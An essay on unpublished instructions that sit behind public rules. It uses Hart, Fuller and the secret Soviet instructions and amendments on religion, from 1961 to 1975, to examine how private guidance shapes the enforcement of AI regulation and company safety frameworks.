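# Unpublished instructions behind public rules: the Soviet laws on religion and the enforcement of AI rules

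## What a published rule leaves to those who apply it

An unpublished instruction is a written direction on how to apply a published rule, given only to the people who apply it. The rule may be a law, a regulation, a code of practice or a company's public commitment. For decades, Soviet officials applied a published law on religion through instructions they had orders to keep from believers. Governments and companies are now writing rules for advanced AI systems, and they also keep some of the instructions for applying them private. Whether publishing the instructions would help in either case depends on what role they play in turning a general rule into a decision about one person or firm.

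### From a general rule to a single decision

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, gave the best-known example of the difficulty in a 1957 lecture at Harvard. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that the words alone do not decide.

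The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even this view relied too much on the wording of the rule. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he argued that people find the car an easy case only because they can see what the rule is for. He asked what Hart would do if some residents wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He also imagined a law that fined people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police reached him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger slept, but a judge may be more faithful to the law by fining the other man and freeing the passenger.

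Hart and Fuller disagreed about where interpretation begins, but on either view somebody has to supply what the text leaves open. In a court the judge does this, and in an agency with a hundred local officials head office usually does, by writing down how to treat bicycles so that officials in different towns treat them the same way. There is nothing sinister in that, and an agency that gave its staff no directions would probably be less fair.

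It helps to distinguish the law, public guidance, unpublished instructions and single decisions. The law is the general text, such as "no vehicles in the park". Public guidance is an explanation that anyone can read, such as a notice at the gate that cyclists may enter if they dismount. An unpublished instruction also explains how to apply the law, but only the wardens see it, and it may require them to turn all cyclists away. The single decision is what a warden does when a cyclist arrives. A cyclist who is turned away can compare that decision with the law and the notice, but she cannot tell whether the warden made a mistake or followed orders, so she does not know whether to complain about the warden or the orders.

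Secrecy about a single decision is much older and more familiar than secrecy about the rule behind it. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, notes that few people object when a judge issues a particular search warrant under seal, but secret rules on when the police may search would be intolerable. Dorf (2013), in *Secret Law*, made a similar point about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance requests behind closed doors. Closed proceedings had mostly meant the secret application of known rules, often with a chance to contest the result later in open court, but this court had built up a secret body of case law in more than a dozen decisions. "Secret law" in this sense means unpublished rules or interpretations that a public body treats as binding when it decides cases. An unpublished memo on which applications to refuse would generally count, but one on how to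 file them would not.

### Fuller's case for making rules known

Fuller came to the subject through Nazi Germany, where there were repeated rumours of secret statutes. In his 1958 essay, he wrote that people have argued about the lawmaker's duty to make laws known at least since the Secession of the Plebs, when the common people of early Rome walked out of the city in protest. In modern states, he argued, the problem is most likely to come from a more ordinary source, unpublished administrative directions. The officials who issue them often believe in good faith that they are only arranging their office's internal business. But an agency's internal procedures can seriously affect a citizen's rights, which gives the citizen grounds for complaint.

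Fuller then took the extreme case of Germany under Hitler, where unpublished instructions to officials could override the wording of any published law by imposing an "outrageous interpretation" on it. In that sense, he wrote, the meaning of every law was secret. Publishing the law may therefore not be enough. A government can publish every statute and still leave people ignorant of the rules they live under if it withholds its instructions to officials on how to interpret those statutes.

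Fuller made the point part of a general theory in *The Morality of Law* (1964), which tells of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One failure is not making the rules available to the people who must follow them. Another is a mismatch between the rules as announced and the rules as officials administer them. An unpublished instruction can produce both, and the failure to publish it hides the mismatch. In a passage that Dorf quotes from the revised edition, Fuller gave two reasons for publishing laws besides fair warning: publication opens them to public criticism, and without it there is "no check against a disregard of them" by the officials in charge. Dorf used the passage to answer the argument that secret surveillance law is acceptable because it binds only officials, who can read it. Those officials may have fair warning, but secrecy removes the check on whether they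 follow a rule meant to restrain them.

Fuller also made the stronger claims that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule the state keeps secret from him, and that a state which publishes none of its rules has no legal system at all. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of course notes from Pomona College, answers that a state can have laws nobody is morally obliged to obey. The notes add that a villain directing henchmen would also have to follow Fuller's advice, since henchmen cannot carry out orders they have never heard, which makes the advice look more like a guide to effectiveness than a morality. Both objections seem sound, but they do not refute the narrower claim that the rule of law depends on people being able to find out the rules. That claim is enough here, because a Soviet instruction could close a church whether or not it counted as law.

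Later writers have asked what "known" should mean. Celano, in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, starts from reasons close to Fuller's: a rule cannot guide people who have not heard of it, and it is normally unjust to punish people for breaking a rule they had no way of learning. He then imagines a state that sends every citizen the law in a sealed envelope. Every citizen knows the law, which satisfies both reasons, but Celano thinks many people would still be inclined to deny that such laws are public. The citizens lack common knowledge of the law. A fact is common knowledge in a group when each member knows it, each knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. Celano concedes that a large society can hardly achieve this in full and settles for an approximation.

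A regulator can tell a firm in a private letter what it wants. The firm then has fair warning, but neither the firm nor anyone outside can tell whether the regulator told a competitor the same thing.

### The Soviet laws on religion

The Soviet government separated church from state, and school from church, by a decree of January 1918. Under Article 12 of the decree, religious associations could not own property and did not have "juridical personality", the legal standing to make contracts or hold assets in their own name. Article 124 of the 1936 constitution promised citizens freedom of worship and freedom of anti-religious propaganda. Neither text gave much detail on how a congregation should run its affairs.

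Parts of the Law on Religious Associations of 8 April 1929, translated into English as the *Law on Religious Organizations* (1929), are exact. It was a law of the RSFSR, the Russian republic, which was the largest in the Soviet Union. A religious society needed at least twenty believers aged eighteen or over, and a smaller number could form a "group of believers". Neither could begin its activities until it had registered, which meant getting state permission to meet. Religious associations could not give material aid to their members, hold special meetings for children, young people or women, run Bible circles or libraries, or provide medical care. Worship in a church building needed no further permission, while an open-air procession usually needed an application two weeks ahead.

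Other parts of the law left decisions to officials. They had one month to register a group or tell it they had refused, and the relevant article gives no grounds for refusal. They could also exclude "certain persons" from a congregation's executive body without stated grounds. A regional executive committee could take over a church building if it was "indispensable for state or social needs", though the believers had two weeks to appeal to Moscow and kept the building in the meantime. Someone had to decide what counted as a social need and whom to exclude. Believers could learn from the law what a congregation must not do, but very little about how to get one registered.

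Walter Sawatsky's article *The New Soviet Law on Religion* (written in 1976) reported that the 1929 law had long been almost impossible to obtain in the Soviet Union, and that believers often did not know which law they were accused of breaking. The gap between the law's text and its enforcement sometimes helped them. After Stalin reached an understanding with the Orthodox leadership in 1943, officials ignored the more restrictive articles without repealing them. The churches gained real freedoms but, as Sawatsky observes, had to live with the fear that the state would one day enforce the law as written again.

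The upper ranks of Soviet legal acts, at the level of the whole union, were laws of the Supreme Soviet (the parliament), edicts of its Presidium (which acted for it between sessions), and decrees of the Council of Ministers (the government). The 1918 decree and the 1929 law, which was formally also a decree, are older than this scheme. Below these acts came instructions, in which a state body told officials how to apply them. Even acts in the upper ranks were not always published. Sawatsky, in *Secret Soviet Lawbook on Religion*, cites one scholar's estimate that more than 80 percent of all decrees, on every subject and not just religion, went unpublished. The government sent such a decree to a limited number of agencies, which passed its substance down to their subordinates as administrative orders.

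The legal basis for keeping such instructions unpublished was an act of 1958. It exempted laws and decrees that lacked "general significance" or were not "of a normative character", requiring the state only to inform the persons affected. Sawatsky objects that this exception could hardly fit rules on religion, which still touched at least a third of the population. Officials could be open about the practice among themselves. In May 1961 the regional government of Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, sent its district officials a secret letter, available in English as the Kostroma Regional Soviet's *New Laws Tightening Church Autonomy* (1961). Enclosed was a new instruction on religion, with orders to keep it from believers and clergy and to cite the published 1929 decree when dealing with them.

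The bodies that issued such instructions date from the war. *“Religious Cults”, Particularly Lutheranism, in the Soviet Union in 1944-1949* (Altnurme, 2002) recounts from the archives how the government created a council for the Russian Orthodox Church in 1943 and another for all other faiths in 1944. In December 1965 the government merged them into the Council for Religious Affairs. The councils worked through commissioners (also translated "plenipotentiaries"), officials posted to the regions and republics. In 1946 the council for the other faiths had 145 commissioner posts, of which 131 were filled. By early 1948 it employed 152 commissioners, 40 of them part time.

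The merged council received a charter in May 1966, the *Statute of the CRA*, which the government did not publish at the time. Under it, the council decided whether to register congregations and whether to open or close houses of prayer. It could also issue binding orders to religious organisations and report offenders for prosecution. The council and its commissioners could explain to other state bodies how the legislation on religion applied, so the body that interpreted the law also decided cases under it. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Lecture by Furin (USSR Council for Religious Affairs)* (2021), from an online edition of the Soviet underground bulletin, summarises a 1976 letter of complaint by two Orthodox dissidents, Lev Regelson and the priest Gleb Yakunin. They objected that registration gave a congregation permission to exist rather than recording its existence, and that only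 the council could grant or refuse this permission.

### AI rules, and what the comparison covers

Rules for advanced AI come from more sources than Soviet rules on religion did. The main statute is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. There are also voluntary codes, such as the EU's code of practice, which those developers may sign to show that they meet the Act. Regulators, including the European Commission's AI Office, supervise companies and tell them what they expect, often in private. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for the review of models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified process. The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models.

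Open words are easy to find in AI rules. A company may promise to release a dangerous model only with "adequate" safeguards, and a statute may require it to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level. To apply these words, someone has to decide which tests to run, what score counts as a warning, and who may grant an exception. If a company or regulator writes these decisions down for its staff but does not publish them, they are unpublished instructions in the same sense as the park wardens' memo.

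The Soviet case and the AI cases all differ in who writes the rule that officials or staff actually apply, who can read it, and who can contest it. In the Soviet case, the councils and the bodies above them wrote it and officials read it. Believers could hardly dispute an instruction whose existence local officials had orders to conceal. A regulated AI company may know what its supervisor wants while its customers and competitors do not. With a safety framework, the company writes both the public promise and the internal instruction, then decides whether it has kept the promise. Fuller's argument about the check on those who apply the rule has considerable force there, but his argument from fair warning has little, since the company cannot be surprised by its own instruction.

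The comparison does not extend to the aims or severity of Soviet policy. The Kostroma Regional Soviet told its officials to cut the churches' income and looked forward to a sharp fall in their influence; believers went to prison. AI rules mostly bind large companies with lawyers, and many of those companies say they share the rules' purposes. Some of the secrecy also has a defence that the Soviet instructions lacked, because publishing a test for dangerous capabilities might help a developer to game it. Manes proposes judging secret law by degree, on five scales: how far it affects people outside the government, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it goes. A classified threshold for a few dozen AI models and a hidden ban on registering whole denominations would differ greatly in their effects on people outside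 the government, even if both were equally hard for an outsider to read.

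## How the Soviet secret instructions on religion worked

On 16 March 1961 the Soviet government adopted Decree No. 263, "On strengthening control over the observance of the legislation on cults". "Cult" was the official word for any religion. According to Golubev's *Evolution of Confessional Legislation in the USSR (1953–1964)*, the government used the decree to accuse local authorities of weakening their control over religious groups and ordered them to enforce the law strictly. The decree also made churches easier to close. Until then only the government of a union republic could close one, as Sandar explains in *Administrative Measures to Restrict Church Activity* (2021). Now a regional executive committee could do it if the supervising council in Moscow agreed.

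### The instruction of March 1961

On the same day, the Orthodox council and its counterpart for other faiths approved an instruction on how officials should apply the legislation on cults. It is about ten printed pages long, and much of it repeats the 1929 law. *Peculiarities of the Normative-Legal Regulation of the State-Church Relations in the USSR* (Ostroukhova, 2020) quotes its list of forbidden activities, from charity to playgrounds, nearly all of which would have been familiar to a believer who knew the 1929 law.

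Other parts of the instruction were new. They extended the permission requirement from open-air rites to rites in believers' homes and stopped church headquarters from using their funds to support failing parishes, which bishops had been doing for years.

Officials also had to refuse registration to whole denominations. Sawatsky lists the groups that the councils regarded as anti-Soviet and superstitious: Jehovah's Witnesses, Pentecostals, True Orthodox Christians, the True Orthodox Church, Reform Adventists, a sect called the Murashkovtsy "and others". The published law contained no such list. Twenty Pentecostals could file an application that met every requirement of the 1929 law, and the official would still have to refuse it under a rule the applicants could not read. The words "and others" also let officials refuse groups that were not on the list.

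The instruction also forbade officials to close prayer houses illegally, interfere in religious organisations by administrative order, or "behave rudely towards the clergy or offend the sensitivities of believers". It immediately added that religious rites were permissible only if they did not disturb social order or encroach on citizens' rights. If they did, state bodies could take "all necessary measures".

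Sawatsky asks what an official was supposed to conclude from this. The official might think he had to leave a congregation alone unless it broke a definite rule, or that he could do more or less anything once he had decided it was disturbing order. The ambiguity probably suited Moscow, which could later cite the same page to reprimand him for being either too harsh or too lax.

Believers could go to prison for getting the rules wrong. Under the Russian criminal code of October 1960, a court could sentence someone who broke the laws separating church from state to a year of corrective labour or a fine of up to 50 roubles. Repeat offenders and organisers faced up to three years' imprisonment. Ostroukhova notes that the authorities did not fully list the violations until March 1966. Golubev describes the same delay in Belarus, where the republic's new code had a matching article but the violations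 were not defined until 1966.

### The secret amendment of 1962

The instruction came before the change in the law, the reverse of the usual order. The Supreme Soviet of the Russian republic amended the 1929 law on 19 December 1962, twenty-one months after the instruction, and did not publish the amendments. Sawatsky compared the texts and found that the instruction already contained all the changes, so the amendments merely approved what the councils had been telling officials to do.

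Sawatsky's two articles give different dates for the amendment. The first, finished in May 1976, gives 19 October 1962. Sawatsky was relying on a report by Igor Shafarevich, a Soviet mathematician and dissident, and had not seen the official lawbook that Shafarevich used. By September Sawatsky had a copy. In the second article he changed the date to 19 December and wrote that the article corrected the first one's account of the changes to the law. The December date is more reliable because he took it from the official text.

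The amendments substantially changed 21 of the law's 68 articles and made minor changes to another 12. The changes below probably mattered most to an ordinary congregation.

| Matter | 1929 law as published | After December 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for registration (articles 5 and 6) | A representative could sign for the group | Every member had to sign |
| Closing a church (articles 34, 35, 37 and 44) | Believers had two weeks to appeal | No right of appeal |
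| Losing registration (article 43) | For breaking the contract on the building | For any "violation of the law on cults" |
| Rites in private homes (article 59) | No permission needed | Permission needed from the local authorities |

Under the new signature rule, everyone who wanted a church had to sign a paper that went to the local authorities. Losing the right to appeal was probably worse, since an appeal had let a congregation keep its building for the time being.

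Golubev and Sandar both show that the change on private homes was a requirement to get permission, though Sawatsky describes it as a ban. The distinction made little difference to a denomination on the barred list. It could not register, so it had no building, and an official was unlikely to let a group he had orders not to recognise meet in a flat. Golubev also reports the end of a ban on keeping non-liturgical books in places of worship, though Sawatsky lists that article as unchanged.

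From March 1961 to December 1962, officials enforced requirements that were not in the 1929 law. An amendment then added them to the law, but until the government published most of the changes in 1975, believers could at best find the old version.

### The letter from Kostroma

The Kostroma Regional Soviet began its secret letter of May 1961 with figures on baptisms and burials. From 1959 to 1960, the share of newborns baptised in the region rose from 35 to 38 percent, and religious burials rose from 27 to 38.5 percent of all deaths. Some of the large increase in burials may come from closer counting, but the officials took it as a sign that their atheist propaganda was failing. In two districts, believers refused to hand over the keys of churches closed in 1960 and were collecting signatures to get churches reopened.

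The regional officials gave two reasons for keeping the enclosed instruction from believers and clergy. They said believers had no need to see it, because it contained nothing new and only put the basic laws in order. They also said churchmen who saw it might take it for "some kind of new course" in the state's policy on religion. Officials had to cite the 1929 decree instead, which a state publisher had included in a 1959 collection.

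The second reason mattered mainly because the first was not true, as the same letter shows. The letter suggests that baptisms were rising because of "mass violations" of the law by priests who baptised babies in private homes. But in May 1961 the 1929 law still required permission only for rites in the open air. If officials had reproached a priest for baptising a child in somebody's kitchen, he could have asked which law he had broken, and they would have referred him to a decree that contained no such rule.

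Believers would also have been right to call it a new course. Decree No. 263 cancelled a January 1945 government decision that had favoured the Church, and officials used the decree to take control of parish money away from priests.

The letter mentions a second text that officials could cite. On 18 April 1961 the Synod, the Orthodox Church's governing body, had confined priests to conducting worship and handed parish finances to elected lay councils. To a parishioner this looked like the Church's own decision. Sandar found in the archives of the Orthodox council that on 31 March its chairman, Vladimir Kuroedov, had met Patriarch Alexi and several bishops and told them that the Church had to change its statute. A gathering of bishops confirmed the change in July. One priest recalled that the bishops had come for a saint's day, did not know there would be a council, and found Kuroedov sitting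 beside the Patriarch.

### Who ran the parish

The most useful power the letter gave officials was over the lay councils. The 1929 law already let officials exclude individuals from them. In the Kostroma version, the commissioner and the local soviet had "the right of unlimited rejection of candidates for the church Council". Officials were also to quietly study each congregation and put forward their own candidates, who would work "in a direction necessary to us".

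*Secret Instructions on the Supervision of Parish Life*, a translation of two internal documents, includes a blunter note from a commissioner elsewhere. The note concerns the *dvadtsatka*, the group of twenty parishioners who signed for the church building and legally represented the parish. The commissioner complained that the existing groups consisted almost entirely of old people and "illiterate fanatics", and recommended forming new ones. The commissioner also recommended that local officials then take part in choosing the parish executive and "choose people who carry out our line".

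The commissioner also wrote that a *dvadtsatka* should have twenty members and no more. A congregation with exactly twenty signatories fell below the legal minimum as soon as one withdrew, and officials knew how to make signatories withdraw. *The Struggle of Believers for Churches in 1950–1982* (Ptashinsky, 2025) describes the usual steps. Officials ended the lease on the building and cancelled the priest's registration. They called members of the *dvadtsatka* in to the village soviet and "persuaded" them to resign. A commission then inspected the church and declared it unsafe.

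The Kostroma letter had told officials to allow church repairs only in cases of the greatest need. Fewer repairs must have made it easier for officials to find unsafe buildings. The letter also told them to press parish councils to lower the price of candles, so that churches would earn less.

Sandar collected priests' memories of the new parish executives. One priest, Vladimir Divakov, recalled two men who walked into a Moscow church during an evening service in 1964 and asked for the "red corner", the room for political propaganda in a Soviet workplace. One said he was going to be the chairman and the other the cashier, and the parish meeting then elected them. Another priest said that elders were appointed rather than elected. But Father Alexander Men, later a well-known Orthodox writer, had a believing elder who left church matters to the clergy, and he wrote that the reform had not affected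 him at all.

Commissioners gained similar control over priests. In 1953 Georgy Karpov, chairman of the Orthodox council, assured the Patriarch that the council never interfered in appointments. But during the campaign, a bishop who wanted to move a priest had to clear it with the commissioner first, because the commissioner could refuse to register the priest in his new parish. Metropolitan Nikolai, a senior bishop, explained how commissioners could use this power to close a church without visible force. The commissioner would cancel the registration of an energetic priest and then object to each replacement. Once the church had gone six months without a service, the authorities would close it as inactive.

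From late 1963 volunteers also helped the commissioners. City and district soviets set up "commissions for assisting" in the supervision of the law on cults, and staffed them with local deputies, teachers, finance officials, propagandists and pensioners. Members had to study who attended church, what the priest preached and which young people he was trying to draw in. They also had to prevent baptisms without both parents' consent and report priests who held services in private homes. One of their main tasks was to find ways of "limiting and weakening" religious activity "within the framework of the law". Their guidance included the councils' interpretations of the law, which believers did not have.

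Similar surveys took place in Lithuania. The *Instructions for Soviet Agencies*, marked for official use, told officials there to record the Catholic clergy's sermons and the influence of the most active parishioners, and described the purpose as scientific.

### A lawbook with numbered copies

Some guidance to commissioners was routine office work, and believers would have had little to fear from it. In 1955 the Council for the Affairs of Religious Cults, which supervised the non-Orthodox faiths, approved a set of answers for its commissioners in Central Asia and Kazakhstan. The first question is whether a commissioner may register a second cleric at a mosque that already has one, and the answer begins with mosques where one man physically cannot meet the demand.

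The legal scholar Dietrich Loeber estimated in 1970 that more than four in five Soviet decrees routinely went unpublished. If he was right, leaving a rule on churches unpublished proves little about anyone's motives. The Kostroma letter is better evidence of motive because it gives reasons for keeping believers uninformed.

By 1971 the rules on religion filled a book, *Legislation on Religious Cults*. Its editors were Kuroedov, who now chaired the merged Council for Religious Affairs, and the deputy procurator general, one of the country's most senior prosecutors. A Moscow legal publisher printed 21,000 copies marked "For Official Use Only" and numbered each one so that the authorities could trace a leak. One copy still reached the West, and Sawatsky worked from a photocopy.

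The book has four parts. The second contains Communist Party documents on religion, which had the force of law. The third and longest covers state legislation and includes the 1929 law as amended in 1962, with a footnote marking the changed articles as not for publication. It also contains the 1961 instruction, the charter of the Council for Religious Affairs, a model statute for the assisting commissions, and a 1968 instruction on keeping registers of congregations, with ten sample forms. Laws of the individual republics follow, and then a short section on penalties. A fifty-page supplement describes the denominations active in the country. The editors admit there that the law does not permit missionary activity.

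Kuroedov's introduction lists the intended readers: local executive committees, the council's commissioners, workers in the judiciary and anyone else in an official body that dealt with religion. A judge could therefore look up current law that the believer on trial could not. Georgy Golst, who compiled the book, also conveyed much of its content in a popular commentary, and Sawatsky mentions several booklets of this kind. Believers could learn roughly what the authorities disapproved of from such works, but they could not quote the book's wording to an official or check whether the official had quoted it correctly.

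### What secrecy did for Moscow

Secrecy let the government change its policy on religion without admitting it. Officials could still point to the constitution and to a law that had looked much the same since 1929. This mattered abroad as well as at home. Anderson (1992), in *The Archives of the Council for Religious Affairs*, found a record of a 1959 conversation in which Metropolitan Nikolai warned Karpov that the restrictions were harming the country's image abroad. Nikolai seems to have been bargaining, and the government was sensitive about that image.

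The secrecy also left the clergy open to accusations of breaking the law. In March 1960 Patriarch Alexi asked Kuroedov to print a large edition of the laws on religion, because there were no copies in the provinces and even some bishops had none. Archbishop Ermogen, who opposed the parish reform, wrote to Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that priests mostly broke the law out of ignorance, since the commissioners never explained it to them. Yet in 1961 the atheist journal *Science and Religion* told its readers that breaking the law on cults had become normal behaviour for churchmen. Sandar concludes that the government did not want the clergy to know the law. That may be slightly too strong for the older, published rules, since a priest from Orenburg region recalled that anyone determined enough could go to Moscow and find the law at the Patriarchate, except for some closed articles. But for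 the new rules, Sandar's conclusion fits the Kostroma letter exactly.

Because the whole instruction was secret, believers could not dispute its restrictions or use the parts that protected them. The councils had told officials in writing not to close prayer houses illegally or insult the clergy. A congregation that knew this could have quoted it to the chairman of its district soviet, and then to his superiors.

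### Whether the instructions controlled local officials

Soviet leaders had long thought local officials were too lenient. In October 1958 the party's Central Committee complained in a secret resolution that commissioners often followed the clergy's lead and failed to report what they were doing. Decree No. 263 contained much the same complaint about local authorities, and the Kostroma officials blamed the "weak control" of the soviets below them. The instructions helped to correct this. According to the figures Sandar gives, 4,086 Orthodox churches and prayer houses, or 31.4 percent of the total, closed between the start of 1960 and December 1962.

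Closing churches did not necessarily stop people from practising their religion. *Actions of the Commissioners of the Council for the Affairs of Russian Orthodox Church* (Spiridonova, 2020) shows that officials in the Brest region of Belarus cut the number of churches from 334 to 161 between 1960 and 1965. In 1964 parents there still had 61 percent of newborns baptised.

Officials who went too far were harder to control, and complaints about them appear throughout the documents. In March 1959 Karpov wrote to the prime minister of the Russian republic about growing abuse of believers' rights in several regions. The Kostroma letter mentions "unjustified, crude attitudes" among local officials. In November 1961, eight months after the instruction, the Orthodox council issued a secret resolution criticising officials for closing churches, striking priests off the register and questioning believers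 about their incomes.

In March 1963 it tried again, telling its commissioners that some local soviets were closing churches arbitrarily and then asking Moscow to remove the congregations from the register on the pretext that they had dissolved. Spiridonova found one such case in Smorgon, a town in the Grodno region of Belarus. The authorities closed the church illegally, and the regional executive committee reported that the religious society had dissolved. The regional commissioner, A. Gashnikov, endorsed the request to remove it from the register. Believers sent more than 200 complaints to Moscow. Gashnikov could recognize abuses by local officials. Two years earlier he had reported a village official for summoning a priest out of church on Good Friday and banning services on working days.

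Some of these warnings may have been for show. Anderson points out that official statements on religion routinely included a clause against "administrative actions", meaning the use of orders and force in place of persuasion. Kuroedov's objection to illegal closures was largely practical. At a conference in April 1960 he told commissioners to study their networks of churches and plan how to reduce them, but he also asked for the utmost tact, because closing a church unlawfully tended to make the local population more religious. Commissioners would have noticed that only the reductions gave them a number to report. The council itself went on approving closures, and in March 1964 alone it removed 91 congregations from the register.

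The results varied too much for the written rules to explain them. Both councils issued the instruction of March 1961, so it applied to every faith. Yet Anderson estimates that perhaps 45 percent of Orthodox parishes lost their registration during the Khrushchev campaign, while other denominations' places of worship fell 18 percent, from 5,108 in 1958 to 4,187 in 1964. The Lutheran total barely changed, going from 451 to 452. Anderson suggests that the government may have targeted the Orthodox, that some groups were better at resisting, and that the Orthodox council was keener on the campaign than the other council, where he found hints of distaste for the harsher measures. In Belarus, the Minsk region lost 75 percent of its Orthodox churches between 1960 and 1965, and the Gomel region lost 30 percent. Officials in both regions had the same instruction, though some of the difference may reflect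 how many churches each region had to begin with.

The merged council's charter, the *Statute of the CRA*, required its commissioners to supervise how local soviets and officials, as well as believers, applied the law. A commissioner could issue a binding order to a congregation that broke the law, but if an official body issued an order that contradicted the law, he could only recommend that it change the order, and he needed the council's consent to do so. He could also ask for proceedings against individual offenders, but he had to work closely with the regional authorities, and the council appointed him on their recommendation.

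In practice the best check on officials came from believers. When the village official banned weekday services, about a hundred parishioners walked from the church to the village soviet and made him withdraw the ban. Anderson found that in the second half of 1964 the Orthodox council occasionally refused to confirm the deregistration of a congregation, often where believers had complained particularly vigorously. Moscow learned things from complaints that its own commissioners would not report. By keeping the rules secret and abolishing the appeal in 1962, the government made it harder for believers, who were the most likely to notice an abuse, to say exactly what was wrong with it. This deprived both the government and believers of the check on officials that Fuller had in mind.

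Some people inside the system saw the problem with unpublished rules. In January 1965, a few months after Khrushchev's fall, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet issued a decree on abuses of believers' rights. That March the council for the non-Orthodox faiths met with lawyers, party officials and the KGB to discuss these abuses. One of the lawyers, Yuri Rozenbaum, criticised the predominance of unpublished legislation that believers had to obey without knowing what it contained. Yet less than a year earlier, the same council had protested to the Central Committee about an article in which he interpreted the law on baptising children so strictly that it seemed likely to encourage abuses.

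The abuses continued. In July 1968 the government of the Russian republic found that some regional authorities had for long periods been ignoring believers' complaints, refusing registration without cause and obstructing congregations' use of their prayer houses.

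## How the Soviet rules came to light and what publication changed

In 1962 about ten young Orthodox priests, led by Alexander Men, began meeting in Alabino, a village outside Moscow, to pray together and discuss their difficulties with officials and with their own bishops. *Freedom and the Captive Mind*, a history of these priests, describes how their complaints grew into a protest that took two years to write. Men wrote three pages on the parish reform of 1961, but Gleb Yakunin found them far too mild and said they had to "hammer" the authorities. Feliks Karelin, a layman who had spent ten years in a prison camp, did much of the final drafting.

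In the summer of 1965 a group of bishops led by Archbishop Ermogen tried a quieter approach and petitioned Patriarch Alexi to rescind the parish reform. Vladimir Kuroedov, the chairman of the Orthodox council, pressured the Patriarch, who refused the bishops' request. When Ermogen would not take his name off the petition, the Church forced him to retire to a monastery.

### The priests' letters of 1965

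Yakunin and his friend Nikolai Eshliman expected many others to sign the finished letters, but nobody else did. They sent the first to the Patriarch on 21 November 1965 under their two names. On 15 December they sent another, the *Statement to N. V. Podgorny* (1965), to the chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet. They told Podgorny that the Orthodox council was running the Church through unofficial oral decrees, moving priests between dioceses and closing churches in large numbers. They wrote that all this violated the constitutional separation of church and state and that the officials responsible were committing crimes. Sawatsky notes that they also asked the government to make the council's legal powers public.

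A list of the council's powers was a small thing to ask for. A priest knew from experience that a commissioner could stop him from serving, but he could not find out whether any law allowed it. With a list, he could at least have compared what the commissioner did with what the government had authorised. Even if an order was oral and left no text to publish, he could have pointed out that nothing on the list covered it.

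The government did not publish the powers. That same month it merged the two councils into the Council for Religious Affairs. In August 1966 Kuroedov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the new council had a much greater role in supervising the laws on cults and "correspondingly greater powers". He did not say what those powers were, although the council's charter was already three months old. Legal commentaries of 1970 and 1974 described the powers only in general terms.

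The Patriarch banned both priests, Yakunin and Eshliman, from ministry in 1966. Kuroedov later wrote that Yakunin had broken church discipline. Yakunin wrote in his *First Open Letter to Patriarch Aleksi II* (1994) that the Patriarch was obeying an order from the KGB and the council, and that the ban lasted 21 years. If he was right, he lost his parish through the kind of hidden order he had complained about. The priests' letters reached the West in the late spring and early summer of 1966 and caused a sensation, because Western scholars had until then relied mostly on the Soviet press and the testimony of individual believers. But the priests had no copy of the officials' instructions, so they could describe only what the officials did.

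### From a footnote to the whole book

Igor Shafarevich had seen the instructions. In May 1971 he reported on the laws on religion to the physicist Andrei Sakharov's Human Rights Committee. He drew on the restricted lawbook issued that year and listed the articles the government had secretly amended in 1962. He was indignant that the state held believers to rules it would not show them.

Readers of the report learned that nearly half the law was different, but not exactly how. Sawatsky later found two reasons. Shafarevich's footnotes cited individual laws and instructions, so nobody could tell that he had taken most of them from a single restricted book. He also did not mention that the "1929 law" printed in that book was already the amended version.

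In May 1976 Sawatsky still had to infer the secret amendments. The government had published a revised law the year before, and he found that the articles this law changed matched Shafarevich's list almost exactly. He concluded that only five of the changes were likely to be new, which was partly wrong. When a photocopy of the lawbook reached him later that year, he found that the government had changed at least nine articles in 1962 and again in 1975.

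The photocopy also changed his opinion of the 1975 revision, which he now called comparatively liberal. Most of the changes that had looked especially harsh when published turned out to be thirteen years old, and many of the new ones favoured the churches. When the government published the law as it stood in 1975, believers learned what the rules were, but only the leaked book showed how long officials had been enforcing them.

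The book also let outsiders connect orders with events. In October 1958 the Council of Ministers gave the two councils six months to study how to reduce the number of monasteries and hermitages. About six months later, many monasteries closed. Anyone who saw only the closures could have taken them for local decisions.

### What the government published in 1975

The Russian republic adopted the revised law on 23 June 1975 and printed it in its official gazette on 3 July. Believers could now quote the rules that officials had been applying to them, including the restrictions of 1962. They could also see that the Council for Religious Affairs, which the new text mentioned in 14 articles, had the final say on registering congregations and closing churches. The council's main powers were now in print, ten years after Yakunin and Eshliman had asked for them to be published.

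The most valuable gain was probably in property rights. The old law had denied religious associations legal personality, and the new one dropped that provision. Congregations and church headquarters could now acquire ritual objects and vehicles, and could rent, build or buy buildings, though apparently only with official permission each time. Sawatsky judged that this almost completely restored their legal personality.

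Some churches may have had these rights for thirty years without being able to prove it. In August 1945 Georgy Karpov, Kuroedov's predecessor, wrote to the Patriarch that the government had granted Orthodox bodies much the same rights. His letter was published in the West in 1966 but never in the Soviet Union. Unpublished rules could therefore help believers as well as restrict them, but a parish could use such a right only if an official knew of it and was willing to admit it. Sawatsky thought the rights were very likely permanent now that they were public, because the government could no longer withdraw them quietly.

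The old law had given officials a month to decide on a registration application. The new law gave regional authorities a month to send the council a recommendation, but set no time limit for the local officials who first received the application or for the council, which made the final decision. Officials had seldom kept to the old limit, so delays may not have grown longer. But a congregation that had waited a year could no longer show that officials were breaking the law.

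The new law did not restore the right to appeal against the closure of a church, which the government had secretly abolished in 1962. The council made the final decision, so it was presumably also the highest body that could hear a complaint about it. The council also kept wide discretion, and a group of believers could not tell from the law whether the council would register them. The law did not include the 1961 list of denominations that officials had to refuse.

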